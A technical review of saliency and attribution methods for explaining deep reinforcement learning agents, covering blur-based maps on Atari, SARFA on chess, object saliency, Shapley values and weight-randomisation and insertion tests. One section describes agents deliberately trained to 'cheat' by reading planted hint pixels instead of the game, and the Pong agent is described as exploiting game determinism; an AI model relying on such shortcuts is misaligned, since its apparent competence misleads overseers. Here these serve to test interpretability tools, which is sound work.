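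The factor ‖d‖² also affects the score, because the blur changes large, high-contrast objects more than small or faint ones. A Pong paddle covers more pixels than the ball, so it can get a higher score even if the network is equally sensitive to both.

### Aiming, tunnelling and the winning shot

Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos for the three games in which their agents clearly beat human baselines. They used three episodes of 2,000 frames each and interpreted the videos by eye.

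The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. From ordinary video, Greydanus and colleagues thought that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. They changed their minds after seeing the saliency maps. As the ball approached and the agent positioned itself for the winning shot, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. After the shot, the highlights centred on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent exploited the game's determinism by executing a precise series of actions, and that it had overfitted to this opponent. In a 2017 workshop version, they wrote that the agent ignored most of the screen "probably because" the ball and opponent moved deterministically, but they dropped "probably" from the 2018 version.

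In Space Invaders, the question was whether the agent aimed at individual aliens or fired indiscriminately at dense groups. The actor's map highlighted one alien before the agent fired at it, and the critic's map highlighted the same alien shortly before the reward. This order is consistent with aiming, whereas firing at a dense group would have produced a more diffuse map.

In Breakout, strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores rapidly. Greydanus and colleagues expected possible tunnel sites to stand out from early in the game, but the critic's map highlighted little at first. Twenty frames later, it highlighted the far left of the wall and continued to do so for the next 70 frames. They describe the agent as entering a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. Later researchers tested this interpretation by altering the bricks.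 The map shows only that the critic's prediction of reward depends on those bricks, which would also be true if the tunnel had opened by chance and the agent had no plan to dig it.

xaitk-saliency's *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial for a software library, reruns the method on the same Breakout agent. It reports highlights around the ball and above the paddle for both outputs, and a strong effect of holes in the wall on the critic. The maps are therefore reproducible, but the tutorial infers from them that the agent has learned to create holes, which is open to the same doubt.

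Greydanus and colleagues also saved each network every ten million frames of training and made saliency maps for all the saved versions, using screens from the fully trained agent's games. In Breakout, the early maps were unfocused, but later the actor's map focused on the ball and paddle and the critic's on the tunnel. In Space Invaders, the maps of half-trained agents highlighted the area around the shield in front of the ship, and these agents seemed to shoot without aiming. Later maps highlighted individual targets, including the valuable ship at the top. The Pong maps changed least, shifting slightly towards the ball. In a blog post, Greydanus (2017) adds that the opponent's paddle faded from the map during the winning shot. Using the same screens makes the versions comparable, but a half-trained Breakout agent may rarely reach a screen with a finished tunnel, so its map there shows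 how it responds to an unfamiliar situation.

The maps also suggested why agents did badly in three other games. For several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents, the maps highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts or Pac-Man, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that being caught by a ghost earned zero rather than a penalty. The Frostbite map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen but not the platform the agent had to jump to next, and the Enduro map highlighted distant mountains but not a car ahead. Only the Ms. Pac-Man case led to a finding the researchers could confirm outside the map.

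### Agents that cheat with hint pixels

To test the method on a case where they knew the right answer, Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. One bright pixel marked the action to which a strong expert agent gave the highest probability. They then trained a network to predict the expert's policy from these frames, and called it the overfit agent because it could score well by using the hints instead of the game. A control agent was trained the same way, but with random hint pixels, so it had to use the game itself.

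The researchers stopped training after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human baselines. They could not tell the overfit agents from the control agents by behaviour alone, but the saliency maps differed clearly in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout. The overfit agents' maps highlighted the hint pixels, while the control agents' maps highlighted parts of the game. In some frames, an overfit agent's map also highlighted the ball.

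This is better evidence than the readings of the strong agents, because the hints were very useful to the overfit agents during training but useless to the control agents. It shows that the method can find a decisive cue that is plainly visible on the current screen. It is weaker evidence that the method can find cues that overlap with other information.

The researchers then showed 31 students at Oregon State University Breakout videos of an overfit agent and a control agent. The students watched the plain videos first, then the same videos with saliency maps, and answered questions after each pair. The table shows which agent they said had the more robust strategy.

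| What the students watched | Can't tell | Overfit agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with saliency map | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

The number of students who chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18 of 31. Students generally commented that they had switched after seeing that the other agent attended mainly to "the green dots". The other 13 still chose wrongly or could not tell. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may also explain part of the change.

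The students also said what visual information they thought each agent mainly used. Without maps, 67.7% said the overfit agent used the ball, and with maps the same share named the hint pixels. For the control agent, the share who named the ball fell from 41.9% without maps to 32.3% with them. The researchers suggest this was probably because the maps also highlighted the paddle and the bricks. The maps helped most students notice the cheat, but green dots outside the field of play are much easier to recognise as a problem than, for example, an overreliance on one paddle.

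### Did the Pong agent ignore the ball?

The Pong interpretation assumes that if blurring the ball hardly changes the logits, the agent hardly uses the ball. That would be reasonable for a network without memory, but this network's output depends on every screen so far, and the method blurs only the latest one. In both the notebook by Greydanus and colleagues and the xaitk-saliency code, each blurred screen enters the network with memory computed from earlier, unblurred screens. That memory may already contain the ball's path.

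A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a network estimates the ball's position at each step as

estimate = 0.9 × (position predicted from memory) + 0.1 × (position on the current screen)

If blurring makes the ball's position on the current screen wrong by 10 pixels, the network's estimate of that position is wrong by only 1 pixel. The estimate of a second network that relied on the current screen alone would be wrong by 10. The saliency score squares the change in the logits, so if both networks' logits respond to the estimate at the same rate, the first network's score is one hundredth of the second's, even though both base their actions entirely on the ball.

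Pong suits a network that follows the ball in memory, since the ball travels in straight lines between bounces. The map after the winning shot is also consistent with such a network. When the ball leaves the paddle in a new direction, a prediction based on its old path is wrong, so the current screen should matter more for a moment. The explanation that predictable movement requires little attention to each frame is compatible with this kind of agent too, and does not imply that the agent plays a fixed series of actions. The hint pixels avoided this ambiguity because each new hint appeared only on the current screen.

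Some evidence for the fixed series comes from Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018). *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* converted recurrent agents into finite-state machines, which have a limited list of memory states and rules for moving between them. The researchers forced the network's memory and its description of the screen through small bottlenecks whose units could only be −1, 0 or 1, recorded the combinations that occurred during play, and merged equivalent ones. A perfect Pong policy needed only 3 memory states and 10 kinds of observation. In some games the agents did not use memory in any meaningful way, and in others they did not use their observations.

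Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, studied such machines before any states were merged. One Pong machine had 383 states and no point at which the next state depended on the screen, yet it won with the maximum of 21 points. In all seven Atari games they tried, they could remove every such decision point without lowering the score. They also describe the minimal Pong machine as needing no memory. Both findings can hold in a game that unfolds identically every time, because either the current screen or a step count held in memory is enough to identify the current point in the game.

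This shows that a fixed series of actions can win deterministic Pong, but not that the original network would ignore a ball that appeared somewhere else. A machine built from recorded games can branch only where those games varied. The agent that Greydanus and colleagues studied also may not have played a fully deterministic game. Their notebook runs "Breakout-v0", a Gym version that repeats each action for a random two to four frames. If they used the corresponding version of Pong, a fixed series of actions would soon have fallen out of step with the ball.

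### Measuring the part that memory plays

Greydanus and colleagues acknowledged the gap, and Greydanus called memory "one major limitation" of the technique. In a preliminary experiment, they reduced every value in the LSTM's memory by 1% and measured the effect with the same kind of score. Memory mattered most to the Pong and Breakout agents just before the ball reached the paddle. Its role in Space Invaders was less clear.

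For Pong, this is roughly when the map showed little response to the ball, so the result favours the idea that the agent follows the ball in memory. The support is weak because, as the researchers point out, the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance just before contact. Shrinking the whole memory also cannot show whether it holds the ball's path, a step count or something else.

A one-frame map also omits what the current screen contributes to later decisions. In the example above, the position on the current screen has a weight of 0.1 now, 0.09 at the next step, 0.081 at the step after that, and so on, provided the prediction carries the old estimate forward. These weights add up to 1, and the map captures only the first. This is mostly not a problem for DQN, because an investigator can blur the ball in all four of its input screens.

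How much a policy depends on the past varies by game. Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, estimated how much information past behaviour carried about the current actions of DQN agents and found sharp differences across 49 Atari games. Recurrent agents may even depend on screens that they have no reason to remember. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, trained agents with seven kinds of memory on games whose current screen shows everything relevant. They traced the gradient of the final Q-values back through memory to every earlier screen. Screens from the first two-thirds of an episode significantly influenced those Q-values in all the games, even though the networks had a connection that bypassed memory. Adding noise to a single past screen could also change the agent's preferred action long afterwards.

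Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, condense such gradients into an average number of steps back:

range = Σₜ wₜ(T − t) / Σₜ wₜ

where T is the last step of a stretch of play and wₜ is the average sensitivity of all later outputs to the observation at step t. They compared this number with a direct test, which rebuilds the memory from only the last few observations and checks whether the agent still performs well. The two can disagree. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task in which the current observation is nearly sufficient, an LSTM agent had a range of 9.6 steps but reached its best score with a single observation. The formula may be partly responsible, since it counts every lag from the end of the stretch but averages over outputs throughout it. For a policy that always copies the previous observation, it gives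 about 13 steps over a 64-step stretch, when the right answer is 1.

The direct test would be more useful for the Pong claim. An investigator could blur the ball in the last two, five or ten screens, run those screens through the network to rebuild its memory, and measure how much the logits change. If the agent follows the ball in memory, the change should grow as the blur reaches further back. If it plays a fixed series of actions, the logits should barely change.

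## Explaining one chess move rather than the whole position

The squared-change score adds up the changes in all of a network's outputs, so a feature that raises every action's value looks important even if it doesn't affect which action the agent chooses. In chess, for example, losing a queen leaves a player worse off whatever the next move is.

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) discuss a position in which the chess program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6. There the bishop traps Black's rook and queen, and a white knight protects it. White's queen plays no part in this, but both of the earlier methods they tried highlighted it because removing it lowers the value of every move. A black pawn causes a different problem, because removing it makes another move, bishop to b4, more attractive without changing the value of the move to b6. Puri and colleagues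 wanted a map that highlighted the knight but not the queen or the pawn.

### How SARFA scores a feature

Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), needs only the Q-value of each action. In board games it removes one piece at a time, and in Atari games it uses the blur of Greydanus and colleagues. Let s be the original state, s′ the state after the change, and â the action the agent chose in s. The score of a feature follows in five steps:

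1. Convert the Q-values into relative probabilities with the softmax function: P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a).
2. Compute how far the change lowers the chosen action's probability: Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). This is the specificity term.
3. Leave out â and apply softmax to the remaining actions, which gives P_rem(s, a) and P_rem(s′, a). Measure the difference between these two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if they are identical: D = Σₐ P_rem(s′, a) · ln[P_rem(s′, a) / P_rem(s, a)].
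4. Convert D into a similarity between 0 and 1: K = 1 / (1 + D). This is the relevance term, and it is low if the change has reshuffled the other actions.
5. Take the harmonic mean of the two terms: S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

The harmonic mean is low if either term is low. The sums include only actions that are legal in both states, because removing a piece also removes its moves.

The toy agent chooses to go left. Setting the displayed score to 0 lowers both Q-values by 5, so the probability of going left stays at 0.622. Setting the ball to 0 lowers that probability to 0.378. The table compares SARFA with the squared-change score and with the plain drop in Q_left.

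| Input set to 0 | Squared-change score | Drop in Q_left | Δp | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.5 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.39 |
| Displayed score | 25 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Only SARFA ranks the ball, the decisive input, first. The relevance term K contributes nothing here because, with two actions, excluding â leaves only one, so K is always 1.

Adding a third action shows the effect of the relevance term, K. Suppose the chosen action has a Q-value of 3 and two others have 1 each, and removing a pawn raises one of the others to 3. The chosen action's probability falls from 0.79 to 0.47 although its own Q-value has not changed, so Δp is 0.32. K is 0.75, which lowers the score only slightly, from 0.48 (its value if K were 1) to 0.45. The penalty becomes severe when the removal raises the Q-value of an action that was far behind the other alternatives.

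It is debatable whether such a pawn should get a low score. If someone asks why the bishop went to b6 rather than b4, the pawn may be the best answer, since it makes b4 less attractive. Puri and colleagues exclude it because they want to know what makes the chosen move good. Both questions are reasonable, but they require different saliency maps.

SARFA also depends on the scale of the Q-values. Multiplying the toy agent's Q-values by 10 would not change any of its actions, but it would raise the ball's Δp from 0.245 to 0.987. In the Seaquest agent that Wang and colleagues measured, the Q-values of the best two actions differed by about 0.04 on average. If these were the only actions, even swapping their values would give a Δp of only 0.02. Agents that output logits don't have this problem, because softmax then gives their actual action probabilities.

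### Expert annotations and puzzle solvers

Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three experts rated above 2200, roughly master level, marked the pieces that mattered for that move, and pieces marked by a majority counted as important. They then measured how well each method's scores separated the important pieces from the others. SARFA's area under the ROC curve was 0.92, meaning that a random important piece would outscore a random unimportant one about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores. The two earlier methods scored lower, as did each of SARFA's two terms alone and three other ways of combining them. SARFA's area under the curve was still 0.92 after a random piece that the experts considered unimportant was removed.

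In a second study, forty players rated between 1600 and 2000 tried to solve fifteen puzzles. They saw each puzzle either without a map or with a map from one of three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Drop in the chosen action's Q-value | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

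Players solved 16 percentage points more of the puzzles with SARFA's maps than with no map, and took about ten seconds less. They were less accurate with either of the other two kinds of map than with no map. Puri and colleagues suggest that the squared-change maps confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic.

The paper's text does not match these figures well. It describes the Q-value maps as marginally better than no map, although players did worst and took longest with them. Its introduction claims that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and reduced time by 31% over existing approaches, but no comparison in the table gives both numbers. The paper also reports no margins of error. SARFA probably helped the players most, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

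Neither study tests faithfulness. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that the expert annotations measure whether maps coincide with human reasoning, which may differ from the agent's. A program that had memorised all 100 puzzles and recognised each one by the position of every piece would play every move correctly, and a faithful map would highlight the whole board. That map would score much lower against the expert annotations than a misleading map that highlighted only the tactically important pieces.

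The puzzle study has a similar weakness. Its maps explained the correct move, so they worked as hints, but a chess teacher could have drawn equally useful maps without knowing anything about the program.

The expert comparison is still some evidence for Stockfish because its workings are known. Stockfish 10, the version in these experiments, searches through possible continuations and evaluates the resulting positions with a heuristic. If a tactic fails without a certain piece, the search can detect this, so the piece does affect the choice of move. But Stockfish 10 is not a deep reinforcement learning agent, and the argument relies on a kind of knowledge that nobody has about a trained network. For trained agents that play Go and Atari games, Puri and colleagues provide only example maps, which they judged by eye.

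The chess examples show that the saliency maps depend on the move being explained. In one position, each of Stockfish's three best moves was mapped, and a pawn on g7 stood out only for the queen move that protected it. In another, Stockfish sacrificed its queen on h7. Black's king had to capture it, and White's rook could then deliver checkmate because a bishop guarded the king's escape square. The map highlighted the queen, rook and bishop, but it did not show the order of the moves or what the bishop was guarding. Viewers have to work those out from their own knowledge of chess.

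Puri and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Removing pieces cannot reveal that an empty square matters, and it can create illegal positions, which is why their code never removes a king. SARFA also tests features one at a time, so it can miss pieces that back each other up.

### Object saliency explains a predicted reward

The Q-value maps in the puzzle study came from a method called object saliency. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, argued that people think about a game in terms of objects, not pixels. They located objects such as ghosts and pellets by comparing the screen with stored pictures of them. To score an object, they painted it over with the background colour and computed

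w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

where sₒ is the screen without the object. A positive w marks a "good" object, whose removal lowers the predicted reward, and a negative w marks a "bad" one. The sign is an advantage over the squared-change score. But like other maps of a single Q-value, object saliency also picks out objects that affect every action equally.

Iyer and colleagues tested the maps on 40 participants with an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man. In one task, participants watched a short video and judged whether three frames of object saliency came from it. They were right 61.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In another task, they predicted the agent's next move after seeing either three saliency frames or three ordinary screenshots. The saliency group was right in 58.0% of cases and the screenshot group in 56.5%, not a significant difference.

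The comparison put the saliency group at somewhat of a disadvantage because they saw the maps instead of the screenshots and so had less information about walls and the identity of objects. Results also varied between the ten test scenes. In one scene, 75% of the screenshot group expected the agent to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the saliency group correctly predicted that it would continue down towards some pellets. The maps led to significantly better predictions in two scenes and significantly worse ones in another. However, none of these differences would remain significant after a common correction for ten comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.005, because the smallest was 0.007.

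### Shapley values and missing information

SARFA explains an agent's choice of action, whereas object saliency explains a prediction. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that researchers had often applied attribution methods to agents without establishing which of these they were explaining. They also propose explaining the reward that the agent actually collects.

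Their tool is the Shapley value from game theory, which divides the result of a joint effort among the players according to what each one adds. Suppose two parties have 49 seats each in a parliament of 100 and a third has 2. Any two of them can form a majority, but none can alone. If the parties join a coalition in random order, each is equally likely to be the one that completes the majority, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3.

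For an agent, the players are the features of a state. Let F be the set of all n features, and let v(C) be the quantity to be explained when only the features in the set C are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over C ⊆ F∖{i} of [|C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The last bracket is what feature i adds to the set C, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in C come before i in a random order. The values add up to the difference between knowing all the features and knowing none. Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets this condition, treats interchangeable players equally and combines linearly across games.

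Shapley values can handle redundancy because they are calculated over every possible combination of features. In Shrikumar and colleagues' network with two redundant inputs, each input has a Shapley value of ½, because it accounts for all of the change in output when it is added first and none when it is added second.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because n features have 2ⁿ subsets. Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, while for the 28,224 inputs of a DQN the number of subsets has 8,497 digits. Beechey and colleagues calculated exact values for a 4-by-4 version of Minesweeper with 16 features and about 175,000 states. For larger problems, they propose sampling subsets at random. Another method, *groupShapley*, could reduce the number of subsets by scoring groups of features instead of individual ones.

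A trained network needs a value for every feature, so an explanation method has to define the network's output when some features are unknown. Beechey and colleagues average the output over all the states the agent visits that share the known feature values, weighted by how often it visits them. Unlike blurring the ball or removing a chess piece, this never gives the network an impossible state. But it requires estimating the distribution of states for every subset of known features, which is hard in a large game.

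### Behaviour, prediction and outcome

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, extend this work and define v(C) in three ways, depending on what one wants to explain:

- Behaviour: the probability that the agent takes a certain action when it knows only the features in C.
- Prediction: the average of the agent's value estimates over states that share the features in C.
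- Outcome: the return the agent would actually get if it acted on the features in C alone in this state and on full information everywhere else.

Their main example is a self-driving car that passes two junctions, each with a sign that gives a direction and a distance. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. The car follows the signs. It loses 1 point for each action and earns 10 for reaching the destination. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination, and the routes are equally long. At the second, a wrong turn ends the journey. The table gives the Shapley values, which are the same for direction and distance.

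| Sign | Behaviour (turn taken) | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Left, 2 miles | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

At the second junction, a car that has neither feature turns left half the time, for an average return of 4. With either feature, it turns left every time and gets a return of 9, so the two features share the gain of 5. At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but does not affect the return, because both routes are equally good. The prediction value there is negative because the sign shows that the destination is still far away.

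Two other examples show that a prediction may reveal little about a choice. In a small grid where the best move is always north, the return for going north is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row. When the agent is in the lower row, its row contributes −0.5 to the predicted return, even though the agent would go north without knowing its row. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, a perfect player always draws, so every state has a value of zero, no square contributes to the prediction, and a saliency map of the state value would be blank. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the player must look at the opponent's two marks to block it, and the outcome explanation gives those two squares the highest values.

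In earlier studies, maps of a critic or of Wang and colleagues' value branch explain predictions, and maps of an actor explain behaviour. Neither kind shows which features the agent needs to play well. The return depends on the game as well as the network, so an explanation of an outcome is partly about the game. Beechey and colleagues can therefore identify the features needed to play well only by letting the game continue after a choice based on partial information.

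Explanations of behaviour can also miss what happens to the other actions. In another small grid, the column contributed more than the row to the probability of the best action in one state, but both contributed equally to the return. Knowing the column also made the worst action more likely. SARFA's relevance term also responds to changes among the other actions, but it does not depend on whether those actions are good or bad.

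### Information that the network may not use

In the car example, direction and distance get equal credit for the behaviour even if the car's program reads only the direction, which is a serious problem for faithfulness. In the two states the car visits, each feature can be worked out from the other, so the distance alone is enough to predict the turn. Similarly, if an Atari agent ignored a row of correct hint pixels, the pixels would still get credit because they predict its actions.

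One remedy is to fill in unknown features with values drawn independently of the known ones. Direction would then get 0.5 and distance 0, which matches a program that reads only the direction. But the program would also be given signs that never occur, such as one pointing right with a distance of 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues prefer their original definition, partly because a network's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret and partly because trained networks tend to use every feature to some degree. They also state that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning. An investigator who wants to know what the network computes has good reason to draw the unknown features independently, despite the impossible inputs.

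Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's average contribution to behaviour or prediction is always zero over the states the agent visits, because each value measures a deviation from the agent's own average. Contributions to outcome need not average to zero. In one grid from the 2023 paper, where the researchers hid features in every state rather than just one, the horizontal coordinate contributed 1.43 to the return on average and the vertical coordinate 0.64.

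Even exact values need careful interpretation, as a mistake in the 2023 paper shows. In a game where a taxi picks up and delivers passengers, the researchers reported that the vertical coordinate contributed much more to performance than the horizontal one. They explained that knowing the vertical coordinate kept the taxi from attempting a pick-up in the wrong place, which carries a 10-point penalty. In 2025 they disclosed that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates' values. They still considered the explanation partly right, but it had covered only some of the feature combinations used to calculate a Shapley value.

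Beechey and colleagues now recommend treating such explanations as hypotheses to be tested. In Minesweeper, for example, unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome values. One possible reason was that seeing a square unopened made the agent more likely to open it. They tested this by calculating how much each unopened square contributed to the probability that the agent would open it, and the contributions were positive.

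## Testing whether maps reflect the network: five methods on four games

Researchers have mostly judged agents' saliency maps by eye or against the opinions of human experts, and neither approach involves the network. Huber and colleagues ran two tests that involve it. In the first, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones and checked whether the map changed. In the second, they hid the whole screen, restored the pixels that the map ranked highest and checked whether the network's output recovered.

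They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout and tested five methods on 1,000 states from each game. DQN plays Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two games badly, so the tests covered both strong and weak agents.

### Five ways of hiding part of a screen

All five methods alter the screen, run the network again and compare the outputs.

- Occlusion moves a small black square across the screen. A pixel's score is the drop in the chosen action's Q-value when the square covers it, and the score is negative if the Q-value rises.
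- The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues blurs one round spot at a time and adds up the squared changes in all the outputs, which for a DQN are Q-values. Huber and colleagues call it Noise Sensitivity.
- SARFA gives a high score to a change that makes the chosen action less likely without reshuffling the other actions. It works with any kind of alteration, and the main experiment used black circles.
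- RISE hides many regions at once. It makes each cell of a coarse grid visible or hidden at random, enlarges the grid to cover the screen and records the Q-value. After 1,000 such masks, a pixel's score is roughly the average Q-value over the masks that left it visible.
- LIME first divides the screen into superpixels, which are groups of pixels with similar colours. It blacks out random combinations of them and fits a simple model, usually a linear regression, that predicts the Q-value from which superpixels are visible. The fitted weights are the scores. Huber and colleagues tried three algorithms for dividing the screen (Felzenszwalb, Quickshift and SLIC).

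Hiding several regions together helps when inputs are redundant. In Shrikumar and colleagues' network, occlusion gives each of the two redundant inputs a score of 0. A linear regression over the four combinations of present and missing inputs gives each a weight of ½. The average that RISE computes is also higher when an input is visible (1) than when it is hidden (0.5).

But both methods explain a single Q-value, so they have the same problem with the toy agent as occlusion. For Q_left, LIME would assign 1 to the ball and 5 to the displayed score, and RISE would assign 3.5 and 5.5.

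### Randomising the weights layer by layer

The weight-randomisation test comes from image classification, where Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed it as a check to run before using a method. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same when the weights change cannot show what the network learned. The test has four steps:

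1. Compute a saliency map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, compute the map again, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Adebayo and colleagues found that plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was randomized.

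With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random. The method multiplies an averaged gradient by the input, so the bird's shape appears in the map even when the gradient is noise.

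Huber and colleagues ran the test on their agents, whose networks have three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. They measured the similarity of two maps by comparing the ranking of their pixels, their local structure (SSIM), and the direction of their edges (the correlation of histograms of oriented gradients, or HOGs). They counted an inverted map as similar to the original. For calibration, they compared pairs of random maps, whose average similarity was below 0.04 on all three measures.

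The maps from Occlusion, SARFA and RISE clearly depended on the learned weights. LIME's maps did too by two of the measures, but their edges stayed very similar across versions of the network. Huber and colleagues attribute this to the superpixels, which are the same for every version, so their borders produce the same sharp edges in every map even when the scores inside them change.

The blur method was the main exception, because its maps depended little on the output layer, which affects the agent's decision most directly. Huber and colleagues tried two modifications. Painting the spots black instead of blurring them made little difference, but scoring only the drop in the chosen action's Q-value, as occlusion does, made the maps depend far more on the weights.

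A short calculation suggests why. Let h be the activations of the last hidden layer and W the weights of the output layer, so that the Q-values are Wh plus a constant. If blurring a spot changes h by Δh, the spot's score is ½‖W·Δh‖². Now fill W with independent random numbers that have mean 0 and variance σ². With m actions, the average score is

½ · m · σ² · ‖Δh‖²

With a random output layer, a spot that disturbs the hidden layer three times as much as another still scores nine times as high on average. If the original map also mostly reflected the size of this disturbance, randomizing the output layer will leave it largely unchanged. The modified score is w·Δh (up to sign), where w contains only the chosen action's weights and Δh is the change in the hidden layer. When w is random, this score averages zero for every spot, so the old pattern disappears.

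Huber and colleagues conclude that the original formula fails because it includes every action, and present this as the first computational evidence for Puri and colleagues' criticism. But the modified formula also drops the squaring, so it keeps the sign of each change, and Adebayo and colleagues had found signs to be especially sensitive to randomisation. Testing a formula that squares the change but includes only the chosen action's Q-value would show which of the two differences matters.

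### What passing or failing means

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should satisfy, but passing it does not show that a map is right. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would pass with maps of pure noise, because the maps would change completely at every step. *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, which applied the test to an image classifier in 2025, goes too far in taking the low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

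Failing the test is more informative, but also inconclusive. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that the result depends on the task and the images. If a picture contains one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object because nothing else is there. They therefore built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted only that object, while the random network's maps highlighted the others too. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test.

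*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that a failed test may show only that the network's architecture is enough to produce a convincing map for a particular task, so it does not prove that the method is insensitive to weights in general.

This objection has some merit for Atari games, but the screens alone cannot explain the blur method's result. Atari games often show small bright objects on a black background. Blurring or blackening an empty region changes nothing, so the maps highlight the objects whatever the weights are. Occlusion has the same limitation on the same screens, yet its maps changed much more.

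### Restoring the screen pixel by pixel

The insertion test starts with a fully hidden screen. Huber and colleagues uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, beginning with those the map ranked highest. After each step they ran the network and recorded its output for the action that the map explained. If the map ranks the important pixels highest, the output should rise early, which gives a large area under the curve of output against pixels uncovered. They decided against the opposite test, deleting the highest-ranked pixels first, because it resembles the way these methods make their maps.

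They measured two outputs. The first was the action's Q-value, divided by its value on the complete screen so that every curve ends at 1. This Q-value mostly reflects the value of the state. The second was an estimate of the advantage, the action's Q-value minus the average over all actions. They also hid the screen with either black or random pixel values, which makes four versions of the test.

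The test favours maps that rank features that raise the Q-value above features that lower it. Suppose the Q-value is 3 on a black screen, a visible pellet adds 4 and a visible ghost subtracts 5. Uncovering the pellet first takes the Q-value from 3 to 7 and then to 2, while uncovering the ghost first takes it from 3 to −2 and then to 2. A map that ranks the ghost first therefore gets the smaller area, although the ghost has the larger effect. Occlusion keeps the sign of each change and would rank the pellet first. The blur method squares the change and would rank the ghost first, so the test puts it at a disadvantage even when it correctly identifies what the network uses.

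### Black screens and random pixels

The table gives the average areas when black pixels hid the screen. The LIME column is for the best of its three versions, and the last column is for maps with random scores.

| Output and game | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Q-value, Frostbite | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
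| Q-value, Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Q-value, Breakout | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
| Advantage, Pac-Man | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, Frostbite | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Advantage, Space Invaders | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Advantage, Breakout | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

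Occlusion had the largest Q-value area in Pac-Man and Frostbite, and LIME had the largest in the other two games. SARFA had the largest area for the advantage in every game except Breakout. This fits what the methods compute, since occlusion measures a drop in one Q-value and SARFA compares actions. The maps show the same difference. In the Pac-Man maps that Huber and colleagues inspected, the other methods frequently highlighted the displayed score, but SARFA never did. SARFA also ignored the score in the toy agent.

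Some of the areas are suspiciously large. Every Q-value curve ends at 1, so an average of 5.65 for Frostbite means partly hidden screens often produced much higher Q-values than the complete screen. A map can therefore score well by inflating the network's Q-values instead of restoring its original output. Dividing by the original Q-value can add to the effect, because states with low values can dominate the average. In Pac-Man, the original value was around 1 in some states and 50 in others.

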